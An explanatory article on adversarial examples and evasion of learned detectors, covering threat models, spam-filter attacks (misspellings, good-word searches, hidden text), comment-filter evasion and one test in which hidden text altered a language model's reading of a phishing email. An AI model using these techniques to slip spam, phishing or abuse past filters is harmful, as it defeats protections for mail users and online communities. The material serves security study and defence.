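# Adversarial Examples as a Security Problem: How Attackers Evade Learned Detectors

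## What evasion is and how it differs from ordinary error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, without changing the input's meaning or function. For example, an advertisement for pills still advertises pills if the sender misspells the word, and a malicious program still does its damage if someone adds harmless data to the end. Attackers have a reason to make such inputs when a model protects something, such as an inbox or a company network, and security researchers call this practice evasion.

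*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a paper on spam filters. Wider attention came about ten years later, when researchers found that pixel changes people could barely see altered the output of neural networks for recognising objects in photographs. These systems are very different but fail in similar ways, and how a detector reaches a decision helps explain why.

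### From an input to a decision

A learned detector is a model trained on labelled examples to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so nobody writes the detector's rules by hand.

The detector first turns each input into a list of numbers called features. For an email, these might be counts of each word; for a program, its size and the functions it calls; for an image, the brightness of every pixel. The set of all possible lists is the feature space. The real emails, files and apps make up the problem space. An attacker has to deliver a real object, but some lists of numbers don't correspond to one, so an attack that works in feature space may be impossible to carry out.

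The model then combines the features into a score. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes in detail how a statistical spam filter called SpamBayes does this. SpamBayes estimates for each word how likely an email containing it is to be spam, then combines these estimates as if the words occurred independently of one another. Finally, the detector blocks the input if its score is above a threshold. SpamBayes has two thresholds and labels messages that score between them "unsure".

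The simplest kind of score is a weighted sum:

$$s(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the features, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are weights learned in training, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose the word "meeting" has a weight of −1.5, the threshold is 3, and a spam message scores 4. Adding "meeting" once lowers the score to 2.5, so the message passes with its advertisement unchanged.

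The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every input. In a neural network, the slopes differ from input to input, but anyone who has the parameters can calculate them. Biggio and Roli explain that the gradient is so useful to an attacker because it gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. The attacker takes a small step that lowers the score, recalculates the gradient, and steps again.

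### Why operators cannot simply tighten the threshold

A detector makes two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful input that it lets through, and a false positive is a harmless input that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and because most traffic is harmless, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, a scanner that checks one million harmless files a day raises 1,000 false alarms. If 100 malicious files arrive on the same day and the scanner catches all of them, ten of every eleven alarms are still false.

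Huang and colleagues note that a user whose spam filter blocks a lot of legitimate mail is likely to turn it off, which lets all the spam through.

Dalvi and colleagues calculate that, when no attacker is adapting to it, a spam filter should block a message if the odds that the message is spam exceed the loss from blocking a good message divided by the loss from passing a bad one. If losing a good email is 99 times as bad as receiving a piece of spam, the filter should block only messages that are more than 99% likely to be spam. An attacker can therefore get a message through by lowering the filter's estimate from 99.9% to 98%, without making the message look innocent.

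### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. Poisoning corrupts the training data, which makes the model itself faulty. Huang and colleagues demonstrated poisoning on SpamBayes with emails that contained a large part of the dictionary. Once the filter had trained on these emails as spam, it treated ordinary words as suspicious and began to block legitimate mail. They add that the attacks spammers were known to use against working filters were mostly evasion, done by hiding spam-like words or adding harmless ones. The two can overlap in a filter that retrains on its own traffic, because a message sent to evade the filter may later become training data.

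The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy meant to give the field a common vocabulary. The newest version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, classifies attacks by learning method, stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It is an initial public draft dated 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December, so its terms may still change. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems and uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI".

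The latest final edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses the same dimensions. It places evasion at the deployment stage, when the model is in use, and classes it as a violation of integrity, in which the system keeps running but produces the outputs the attacker wants. The attacker needs control over the inputs but does not need access to the training data.

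### The threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of any defence, because a claim that a system is secure cannot be tested without one. The threat model has to limit the attacker's capabilities, since every detector fails against someone who can rewrite its parameters.

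An evader usually wants the detector to err in one direction. Someone who writes malware wants it to pass as harmless and gains little if the detector flags a harmless program. It also matters whether the attacker needs one particular message to get through or can use any message that sells the product.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly, while in a black-box attack the attacker does not know the parameters. NIST's 2025 edition uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as knowing the features but not the parameters. One of the main black-box methods is the query attack, in which the attacker learns from the model's answers to test inputs. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how they change. If it returns only a verdict, the attacker can still search for inputs where the verdict changes.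 Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The other main method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples against it, and uses them on the real model, where many of them also work.

Biggio and Roli argue that even a "black-box" attacker knows what the detector is for and must have some idea of what it measures. Without that idea, an attacker might add code that never runs, which does nothing against a detector that watches only what a program does when it runs. Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. A system that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, but the reverse does not hold.

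Next come the permitted changes. The change made to the original input is the perturbation, and researchers measure it in whatever unit suits the input, such as pixel values, words or bytes. Much of the work on images allows only small perturbations. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers face such a limit, and they set out a range of possibilities:

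| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can notice | No convincing real case found |
| A given input, with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks ordinary to people nearby | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
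| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Viewers of a pirated match do not mind a cropped picture, so the pirate does not need to make subtle changes. Most attacks on spam and malware detectors belong in the payload row, where the attacker can make large changes as long as the result still does its job. Small perturbations are easier to define and study, and Carlini and colleagues defend work on them for that reason. They argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers as well. But a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail when the attacker is free to make large ones.

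Expense, effort and risk also limit the attacker. In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer alters a message only if the alterations cost less than the gain from getting it through. Testing inputs is risky when a service bans accounts that submit forbidden material. The attacker may also have an easier option than fooling the model. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a road sign is easier than altering it to deceive a self-driving car, and always works. A detector that an expert could beat may therefore still be worth running if it relies on features that are hard to change, or if the people it is meant to catch are unlikely to make the effort.

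### Average error and worst-case error

Developers normally judge a detector on labelled examples that they kept out of training. The error rate on this test set estimates an average over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, meaning a fixed pattern of which inputs turn up and how often. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the underlying quantity is the expected loss:

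$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the distribution and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the output is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate.

An evader does not draw from $D$. The evader looks at how the model behaves and picks an input accordingly. Mądry and colleagues put this choice into the formula:

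$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of permitted perturbations and $\delta$ is one of them. The formula takes the largest loss that any permitted change can cause for each input, then averages these losses over the inputs. With the same 0-or-1 loss, the result is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong either unchanged or after at least one permitted change. Suppose a filter catches 99 of 100 spam messages as first written, but 70 of the 100 can get through either as written or after some permitted rewording. The error rate is 1% by the first formula and 70% by the second. For a detector, the maximum should be applied only to harmful inputs, since senders of ordinary mail are not trying to get their mail blocked.

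The second quantity is far harder to measure. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a decent estimate of an average, but finding a maximum requires a search, usually through more possibilities than anyone can try. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so they almost certainly won't distinguish this system from one that never fails. Someone who deliberately searches for a failure may well find one.

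Any real attack finds only some of a model's errors, so its success rate is a lower limit on the worst-case error, and a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. This is why Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. An upper limit requires a proof that no change of a stated kind and size alters the model's answer, a guarantee called certified robustness. Adversarial training, the most common attempt to reduce the worst-case error, trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

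A detector's accuracy on unaltered inputs can change separately from its accuracy under attack, so a good test score is not enough to decide which detector to buy. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack. A classifier that is more accurate than another on unaltered inputs may also lose accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that even the second formula is incomplete. It still averages over starting inputs drawn from $D$, but a spammer can also choose the starting message.

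### Three hundred tries

Take a filter that misses 1% of spam. A spammer opens an account with the same email provider, writes variant after variant of an advertisement, sends each one to that account and checks whether it lands in the inbox. Suppose that each new variant independently has a 1% chance of passing. The chance that the filter catches all of the first 300 is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one that passes is

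$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

A spammer who tries 69 variants of a message has about a 50% chance of getting at least one past the filter. The spammer then mails the successful variant a million times, and the filter misses nearly all the copies because it gives the same input the same score every time. The model has not changed, so a developer who repeated the original test would again measure a 1% miss rate. If another million ordinary spam messages came in on the same day, the filter would miss about 10,000 of those and about a million of the spammer's, or just over half of all the spam.

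None of this requires gradients or any knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues describe an even simpler version, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs in the hope that the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, because each made some errors on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, adds that for security the frequency of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find and repeat. Even if a filter rarely makes errors, a spammer who finds one variant it misses can send that variant a million times.

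The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and it can make a spammer's chances look better or worse than they are. Variants of one advertisement have a lot in common. If they all link to a website that the filter has learned to associate with spam, the 300th may fail for the same reason as the first. In the extreme case, the filter blocks every variant of 99 advertisements and passes every variant of the hundredth. The average miss rate is still 1%, but a spammer with one randomly chosen advertisement has only a 1% chance of success, however many variants they write. A spammer who learns from each result, however, does better than independent attempts would. If the filter reveals its scores, the spammer can keep every change that lowers the score and drop the rest, so each variant starts closer to the threshold than the last.

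The example also assumes that the provider does nothing while a million identical messages go out. A real provider can count copies, act on recipients' complaints, close the account used for testing, and retrain the filter. These measures limit how long a successful variant stays useful, but the spammer can still look for another.

### Evasion and drift

Every detector in service faces changing data, even without an attacker. People write about new subjects and software companies release new programs, so a model trained on last year's inputs slowly becomes less accurate. Researchers call this drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain on recent examples.

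Evasion and ordinary drift both show up as a rising error rate, but they have different causes. Dalvi and colleagues write that learning methods built for drift let the data change over time but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Under ordinary drift, next month's emails would be the same whichever filter the provider had installed, whereas a sender who is evading the filter shapes them around what it blocks.

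Image spam, which Biggio and Roli describe in their history, is an example of evasion. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, where filters that analysed text could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images to stop the software from reading the text, and defenders trained new classifiers on the images' visual appearance. The spammers made each change to get past the filters then in use. A provider that treated the first image spam as a shift in how people format their email would have had no reason to expect the noise.

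Gilmer and colleagues distinguish evasion from ordinary error by who moves first. If an attacker's procedure is fixed and ignores the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, however odd they look. The defender can collect samples and train a new model to recognise them, just as with drift. If the procedure depends on the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to learn, because retraining changes the parameters and the same procedure then produces different inputs. Retraining can still help the defender, since each round takes the attacker time and money, but the error rate at the end of one round is a poor predictor of the error rate in the next.

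## Misspelled words and innocent words against spam filters

Spam is a good first case because the filter's calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The most popular learned spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from the words in a message. Spammers responded by misspelling words that were evidence of spam and adding words that were evidence of legitimate mail. How well this works depends mostly on how much the spammer can find out about the filter.

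### A filter that adds up words

Training a naive Bayes filter is mostly counting. The training program measures how often each word appears in spam and how often it appears in legitimate mail, then gives the word a weight:

$$w = \ln\frac{P(\text{word}\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

A word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam, negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and 0 if it is equally common in both. The filter adds the weights of the words in a message to a starting value, $\ln(P(\text{spam})/P(\text{legitimate}))$, which reflects how much of all mail is spam. The total is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, although words in real messages tend to occur together.

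Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting value is ln 1 = 0, and the operator wants to block only messages that are more than 90% likely to be spam. That means odds of 9 to 1, so the threshold is ln 9 = 2.20. A message contains "viagra", which is 100 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail and so has a weight of ln 100 = 4.61. It also contains "offer", which is twice as common in spam and has a weight of ln 2 = 0.69. Its other words have weights of 0. The total is 5.30, so the filter blocks the message.

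The spammer can misspell "viagra". A misspelling that wasn't in the filter's training data gets a weight of 0. Or the spammer can leave "viagra" alone and add innocent words such as "seminar". If "seminar" is 20 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, its weight is −3.00.

| Words in the message | Odds of spam | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "viagra", "offer" | 200 to 1 | 5.30 | Blocked |
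| Misspelled "viagra", "offer" | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | Passes |
| "viagra", "offer", one innocent word | 10 to 1 | 2.30 | Blocked |
| "viagra", "offer", two innocent words | 1 to 2 | −0.69 | Passes |

Adding two innocent words makes the filter rate the message as more likely legitimate than spam, even though it still contains "viagra", spelled normally. The filter gives each added word its full weight even if the word is unrelated to the rest of the message.

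Retraining affects the two tricks differently. Suppose the provider retrains the filter on 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones, and "v1agra" appears in 150 of the spam messages and none of the legitimate ones. Training programs usually add a small number to every count to avoid dividing by zero. With one added to each count, "v1agra" is 151 times as common in spam, which gives it a weight of 5.02. The misspelled message now scores 5.71, more than it scored with the correct spelling, because people occasionally write "viagra" in legitimate mail but hardly anyone writes "v1agra".

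An innocent word can't become such strong evidence, because people keep using it in legitimate messages. Suppose "seminar" used to appear in 200 of 10,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 10,000 spam messages. If spammers add it to another 150 of the spam messages, retraining changes its weight from ln(10/200), or −3.00, to ln(160/200), or −0.22. The word is then almost useless to spammers, but real seminar announcements also lose most of the protection it gave them.

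### A million ways to spell one word

Retraining catches a misspelling only if a spammer reuses it, so the number of possible misspellings matters. Brian Hayes's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007) discusses a web page where Rob Cockerham counted about 6 × 10²⁰ ways to spell "Viagra". Cockerham found 62,424 spellings by swapping letters for similar-looking characters, then allowed any of 192 characters in each of the seven positions before, between and after the letters.

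Hayes objected that most of these strings are unreadable, and an advertisement has to be readable to sell anything. He conservatively estimated that at least a million of the spellings are readable. That would still be enough for a program to pick a new one for every recipient, so a filter would be unlikely to encounter the same spelling twice.

Spammers mostly reused the same spellings, at least in Hayes's mailbox. He read about 10,000 spam messages, found 113 spellings of "Viagra", and searched for them in the 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years. A few occurred only once, but "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times, and the correct spellings were the most common. His filter sent nearly all of these messages to the junk folder, regardless of the spelling. One mailbox can't show how well a more determined spammer would have done.

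A filter can also learn to recognise the disguise. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* gives examples of words that spammers had broken up with punctuation or with meaningless HTML tags, which a mail program doesn't display. Some filters removed this clutter to recover the original word and also treated the clutter as further evidence of spam, so even a new spelling gave no protection. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, call this a major advantage for filter developers, because most traces of evasion tricks never appear in legitimate mail.

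### The cheapest disguise

Innocent words do appear in legitimate mail, so they don't give the spammer away so easily. But they take up space and can distract from the advertisement. Dalvi and colleagues treated the choice of disguise as a game in which every change has a price. The spammer starts with a message that scores above the threshold by some gap, which in the worked example is 5.30 − 2.20 = 3.10. Each possible change $i$ lowers the score by $g_i$ and costs the spammer $c_i$. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap:

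$$\min \sum_i c_i\delta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i g_i\delta_i \ge \text{gap}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is 1 if the spammer makes change $i$ and 0 if not. Misspelling "viagra" lowers the score by 4.61, which is enough to close the gap. Each innocent word lowers it by 3.00, so the spammer needs two. If all changes cost the same, misspelling is cheaper. But if the misspelling puts off so many customers that it costs three times as much as an added word, adding two innocent words is cheaper.

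The filter's designer then responds. Dalvi and colleagues built an "adversary-aware" filter, which takes each message it receives and works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into it. If $A(x)$ is what the spammer sends in place of $x$, the probability that a spam message arrives in the form $x'$ is

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

A message that looks innocent can therefore still count as probable spam if spammers would have altered common spam messages into exactly that message. Conversely, a message that scores above the spam threshold is probably legitimate if one easily added word would have brought it below, because a spammer would have added that word.

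They tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10 times the penalty for passing a spam message, the lowest of the three ratios they tried.

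| Changes allowed | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam made naive Bayes useless, but the adversary-aware filter almost completely undid the damage. The adversary-aware filter blocked one legitimate message in the synonym test and none in the other tests, while naive Bayes blocked two in every test.

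But the experiment favored the defender. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all the other's parameters, including the costs of changing a message and the weights of the words, and that the spammer believes the filter is ordinary naive Bayes. The adversary-aware filter therefore faced exactly the spammer it was designed for. A spammer with different costs, or one who knew about the new filter, would choose different changes, and the results don't show how well the filter would handle them.

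Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, with the spammer learning a new naive Bayes model of the filter each time. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer fills the first round's messages with the best innocent words, so the next model treats those words as signs of spam. The spammer then drops them, so the model after that treats them as innocent again, and the spammer goes back to using them.

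### Finding good words with test messages

A real spammer doesn't know the filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much this matters. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also compares a weighted sum with a threshold but sets all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible.

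They set each threshold so that the filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users mislabelling messages. They briefly tried 5% and found the filters easier to evade, so a service that blocked less legitimate mail might be more vulnerable than their main results suggest.

Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it takes to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average, because spammers had long been padding messages with them and the filters had learned from it. Common English words helped, but a spammer needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that were common in ordinary text and rare in spam worked much better. Lowd and Meek found these by comparing news articles, Usenet posts and samples of British English with a public archive of spam. With the best list for each filter, a spammer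 needed fewer than 150 words. But the list that worked best against naive Bayes took 112 words there and 735 against maximum entropy, and a spammer without feedback wouldn't have known which list to use.

A spammer who can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks can do far better, but the spammer learns nothing from most test messages. In the worked example, the message that scores 5.30 is still blocked after "seminar" is added, so the spammer can't tell that "seminar" is a good word. To find good words, the spammer needs to start with a message that the filter only just blocks.

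To find a barely-spam message, Lowd and Meek start with one message that the filter passes and one that it blocks. They turn the legitimate message into the spam message one word at a time, first removing words that the spam message doesn't contain and then adding words that it does. They test each version until the filter blocks one. That version differs by a single word from one that passed, so it is probably close to the threshold. They then add each dictionary word to this barely-spam message in turn. If the message passes, the word is good. With a barely-spam message that scored 2.30 in the worked example, this test would find any word with a weight below −0.10.

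The quick version of the attack stops once it has enough good words. A slower version also looks for the strongest ones by adding a known spam word to the barely-spam message and checking which good words still get the message through. Those words must outweigh the spam word. Repeating this with other spam words narrows the list.

| How the spammer chooses words | Against naive Bayes | Against maximum entropy |
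|---|---|---|
| Best list from public text | 112 words, no test messages | 149 words, no test messages |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 test messages | 20 words, 4,262 test messages |
| Strongest good words found | 29 words, 61,982 test messages | 9 words, 68,987 test messages |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but it was easier to evade with test messages. It relied heavily on a few words. Its strongest good word supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek retrained it to use smaller weights, so a spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

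These lists work for many different messages. A companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), examines how few changes a spammer needs to disguise one particular message, using only the filter's verdicts. The method starts with a legitimate message and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam message. It then undoes changes one at a time, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the result still passes. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its best change would lower the spam score more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, so the method would already have replaced those two with it. The proof assumes that all changes count equally and that the filter is a weighted sum of which words are present.

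The method did better than this guarantee on the Hotmail filters. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, and more than half of the disguises used at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The median number of test messages was 261,000 for naive Bayes, which is impractical for disguising a single message, but it fell to 25,000 when the attacker used only the 1,000 most common words. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the method failed at the start because changing words in the body never changed the filter's classification. A spammer can therefore manage without the full knowledge that Dalvi and colleagues assumed, but only by sending a great many test messages.

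### Would a spammer bother?

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed these attacks and concluded that they were real but "either impractical or defeatable". He called all of them poisoning, although most are evasion. In an earlier experiment, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then gave the spammer feedback through a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. This worked, but he had to send 10,000 messages to one user to find a small set of useful words.

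Graham-Cumming also tried a true poisoning attack. He sent spam messages, each containing one made-up word, to a filter that retrained on its own classifications. He had to send 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 extra messages for each success.

The effect of adding random or common words to spam varied a lot between filters. Wittel and Wu added words to one short spam message and tested 1,000 versions at each length. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes labelled 943 versions legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. Random dictionary words were less effective, but with 400 of them SpamBayes still labelled 858 versions legitimate. A second filter, CRM114, caught every version in both tests. Graham-Cumming notes a criticism that the test messages had very little header information, which most filters rely on. The tests are also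 weak evidence about spam in general because they used a single starting message.

The attack is much more practical when many people share the filter. Graham-Cumming quotes the programmer Paul Graham's 2002 argument that the most innocent words in someone's mail are the names of their friends and the terms they use at work, which a spammer can't guess for each recipient. This argument is strong when a filter is trained on one person's mail, but the Hotmail filters that Lowd and Meek trained used the same weights for everyone. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if the resulting words get 10 million messages through, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

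Graham-Cumming's first remedy is to deny the spammer feedback by blocking remote images, delivery failure notices and error messages from the mail server. He says this defeats the attacks that depend on feedback. It stops a spammer from learning what happened in a stranger's mailbox, but Lowd and Meek's attacker uses a test account behind the same filter. A public email service can't easily prevent this because anyone can open an account. Spammers also still get feedback from recipients' mailboxes. In March 2025, Cisco's security research group, Talos, described spam that used remote images and styling rules to report when the recipient opened or printed it. Wittel and Wu caution that such a report doesn't show whether the filter had marked the message as spam.

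His other remedy is to retrain often, and the evidence for it is better. Lowd and Meek let a simulated spammer add up to 100 words to each message from a list of 1,000 good ones. With the words from the quick search, the attack made the naive Bayes filter block 63% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After they retrained the filters on a separate set of altered messages, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This result is somewhat optimistic, since they used the test data to decide how much weight to give the new examples. More importantly, the spammer kept using the old list and never searched for words that worked against the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

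They considered other defences but thought spammers could get around them. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can put the words into ordinary-looking paragraphs. It could also give random wrong answers to disrupt the search, but a spammer can repeat each test and average the results.

### Text that only the filter reads

In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, adding words hurts the spammer partly because an advertisement buried in irrelevant text sells less. Spammers can avoid most of that loss by hiding the words. Most email today is formatted as a small web page, and its styling rules can shrink text to nothing, make it transparent or move it off the screen. This hides the text from the recipient but not from a filter that processes the page's source. Security companies call this hidden text salting. It can dilute a message with innocent words or split a suspicious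 word into pieces, and Fawcett's examples show that spammers were already using invisible tags to split words twenty years ago.

Cisco Talos reported in January 2025 that the technique had become more common in the second half of 2024. One phishing email posed as the bank Wells Fargo and had invisible characters between the letters of the name. Another was in English but contained hidden French, and Microsoft's filter recorded its language as French. Cisco Talos's March 2025 report described an email that posed as the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield and contained a hidden line promising "yummy soup recipes".

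Cisco Talos tested whether hidden text is a reliable sign of spam by searching messages from 30 July to 1 September 2025 for common rules that hide content. These rules appeared much more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but the sample consisted of messages that customers had reclassified, so it may not represent mail in general. Legitimate senders also use the rules, for example to hide tracking images or to include separate layouts for phones and computers. A filter that blocked every message with hidden content would block many newsletters, so Talos recommends both detecting hidden text and removing it before the rest of the filter processes the message.

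Filters that use large language models have the same weakness if they read an email's source. Talos gave the source of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked about the email's intent. The model's answer changed from "neutral" to "positive" after Talos added a little hidden text. In a second test, hidden text changed the answer from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". Talos used only one email and didn't test a complete filter, so these results don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

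Attackers can also use language models to write different harmless filler for every message. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes phishing emails about expiring shopping rewards that contained hidden stories and project notes. The hidden text added words such as "puppy", "training" and "book" to outweigh words such as "rewards" and "expires". Barracuda, which sells email security, detected more than a million of these emails between April and July 2026. This count shows how widely attackers use the method, but it doesn't measure how many of the emails got past other filters.

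Microsoft (2026) gives more detail about a campaign whose senders offered business loans and put an invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a filter searching for the whole word wouldn't find it. The character came from a little-used block of Unicode, the standard for encoding text. Microsoft's search for characters from this block matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February.

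The disguise did little to get messages past Microsoft's own filter. Microsoft says that other checks, such as those on the sender's reputation and the links, flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. Editing the text doesn't affect those checks. The filter can also read the words from an image of the message as it appears to the recipient. A filter that relied mainly on words might have caught far fewer of the messages.

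The invisible characters also made the messages easier to find because they almost never appear in ordinary mail, just as "v1agra" makes spam easier to find once a filter has learned it. Microsoft's first search, however, repeatedly matched legitimate messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. The senders largely stopped using the trick after 15 May, but the wider campaign, which had begun before they adopted it, continued.

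## Misspellings and invisible characters against comment filters

Websites use learned detectors to find abusive comments, and people who post abuse misspell words to evade them, much as spammers do. Misspellings can matter more here because comment filters often have little information besides the text. Microsoft's mail filter caught disguised spam by its sender and links, but Perspective, one of the most studied comment filters, scores only the text.

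Google and its Jigsaw unit launched Perspective in 2017. They had panels of ten people rate millions of comments from "very toxic" to "very healthy" and trained a model on the ratings. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score, which the site can use to block the comment or pass it to a moderator. Perspective's users include the New York Times, and it processed 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to *Lost in Moderation* (2025).

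### Nine sample comments

Soon after Perspective launched, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine sample comments from its demonstration page and altered the offensive words (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, or put a dot or spaces between letters. These changes lowered the comments' toxicity scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%.

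The following year, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, repeated the nine alterations and got much higher scores. These are four of them:

| Alteration | Original comment, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Altered, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" to "idiiot" | 84% | 20% | 94% |
| "stupid" to "stuipd" | 89% | 17% | 82% |
| "moron" to "mo.ron" | 80% | 13% | 64% |
| "stupid" to "st.upid" | 86% | 2% | 38% |

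Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that Google had updated the model. Only the "st.upid" comment still scored below 40%, the upper limit for Perspective's label "unlikely to be considered toxic". But Hosseini and colleagues had published these exact comments, so we can't tell from the retest whether Google had fixed the general weakness or only trained the model on examples like them.

The 2017 results don't give a success rate, since the attacker could keep trying misspellings until one worked. Hosseini and colleagues found Perspective "somewhat robust" to random changes, but a misspelling that worked in one comment was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them.

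They also found false positives. Adding "not" to the comments barely lowered their scores. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. The model seemed to rely heavily on individual words, which would explain why misspelling those words worked so well.

### How one letter changes what the model reads

A language model calculates with numbers, so software called a tokeniser first splits the text into units called tokens and replaces each with a number. A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary of whole words and represents every other word with the same "unknown" token. Most newer models use a subword vocabulary, which contains common words and fragments that the tokeniser can combine to represent other words.

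A simplified subword tokeniser might have a vocabulary that includes "idiot", "id", "ii" and "ot". It works from left to right and always picks the longest entry that fits, so it turns "idiot" into one token. That token occurred in many training comments that people rated as toxic, so the model learned to treat it as strong evidence of abuse.

The tokeniser has no entry for the whole word "idiiot", so it takes the longest entry that fits the beginning, "id", then "ii" and finally "ot". Instead of the token for "idiot", the model receives three tokens it learned mainly from words such as "identity", "Hawaii" and "pilot". It can still learn that these fragments together form an insult if the misspelling appears often enough in its training data, but not otherwise.

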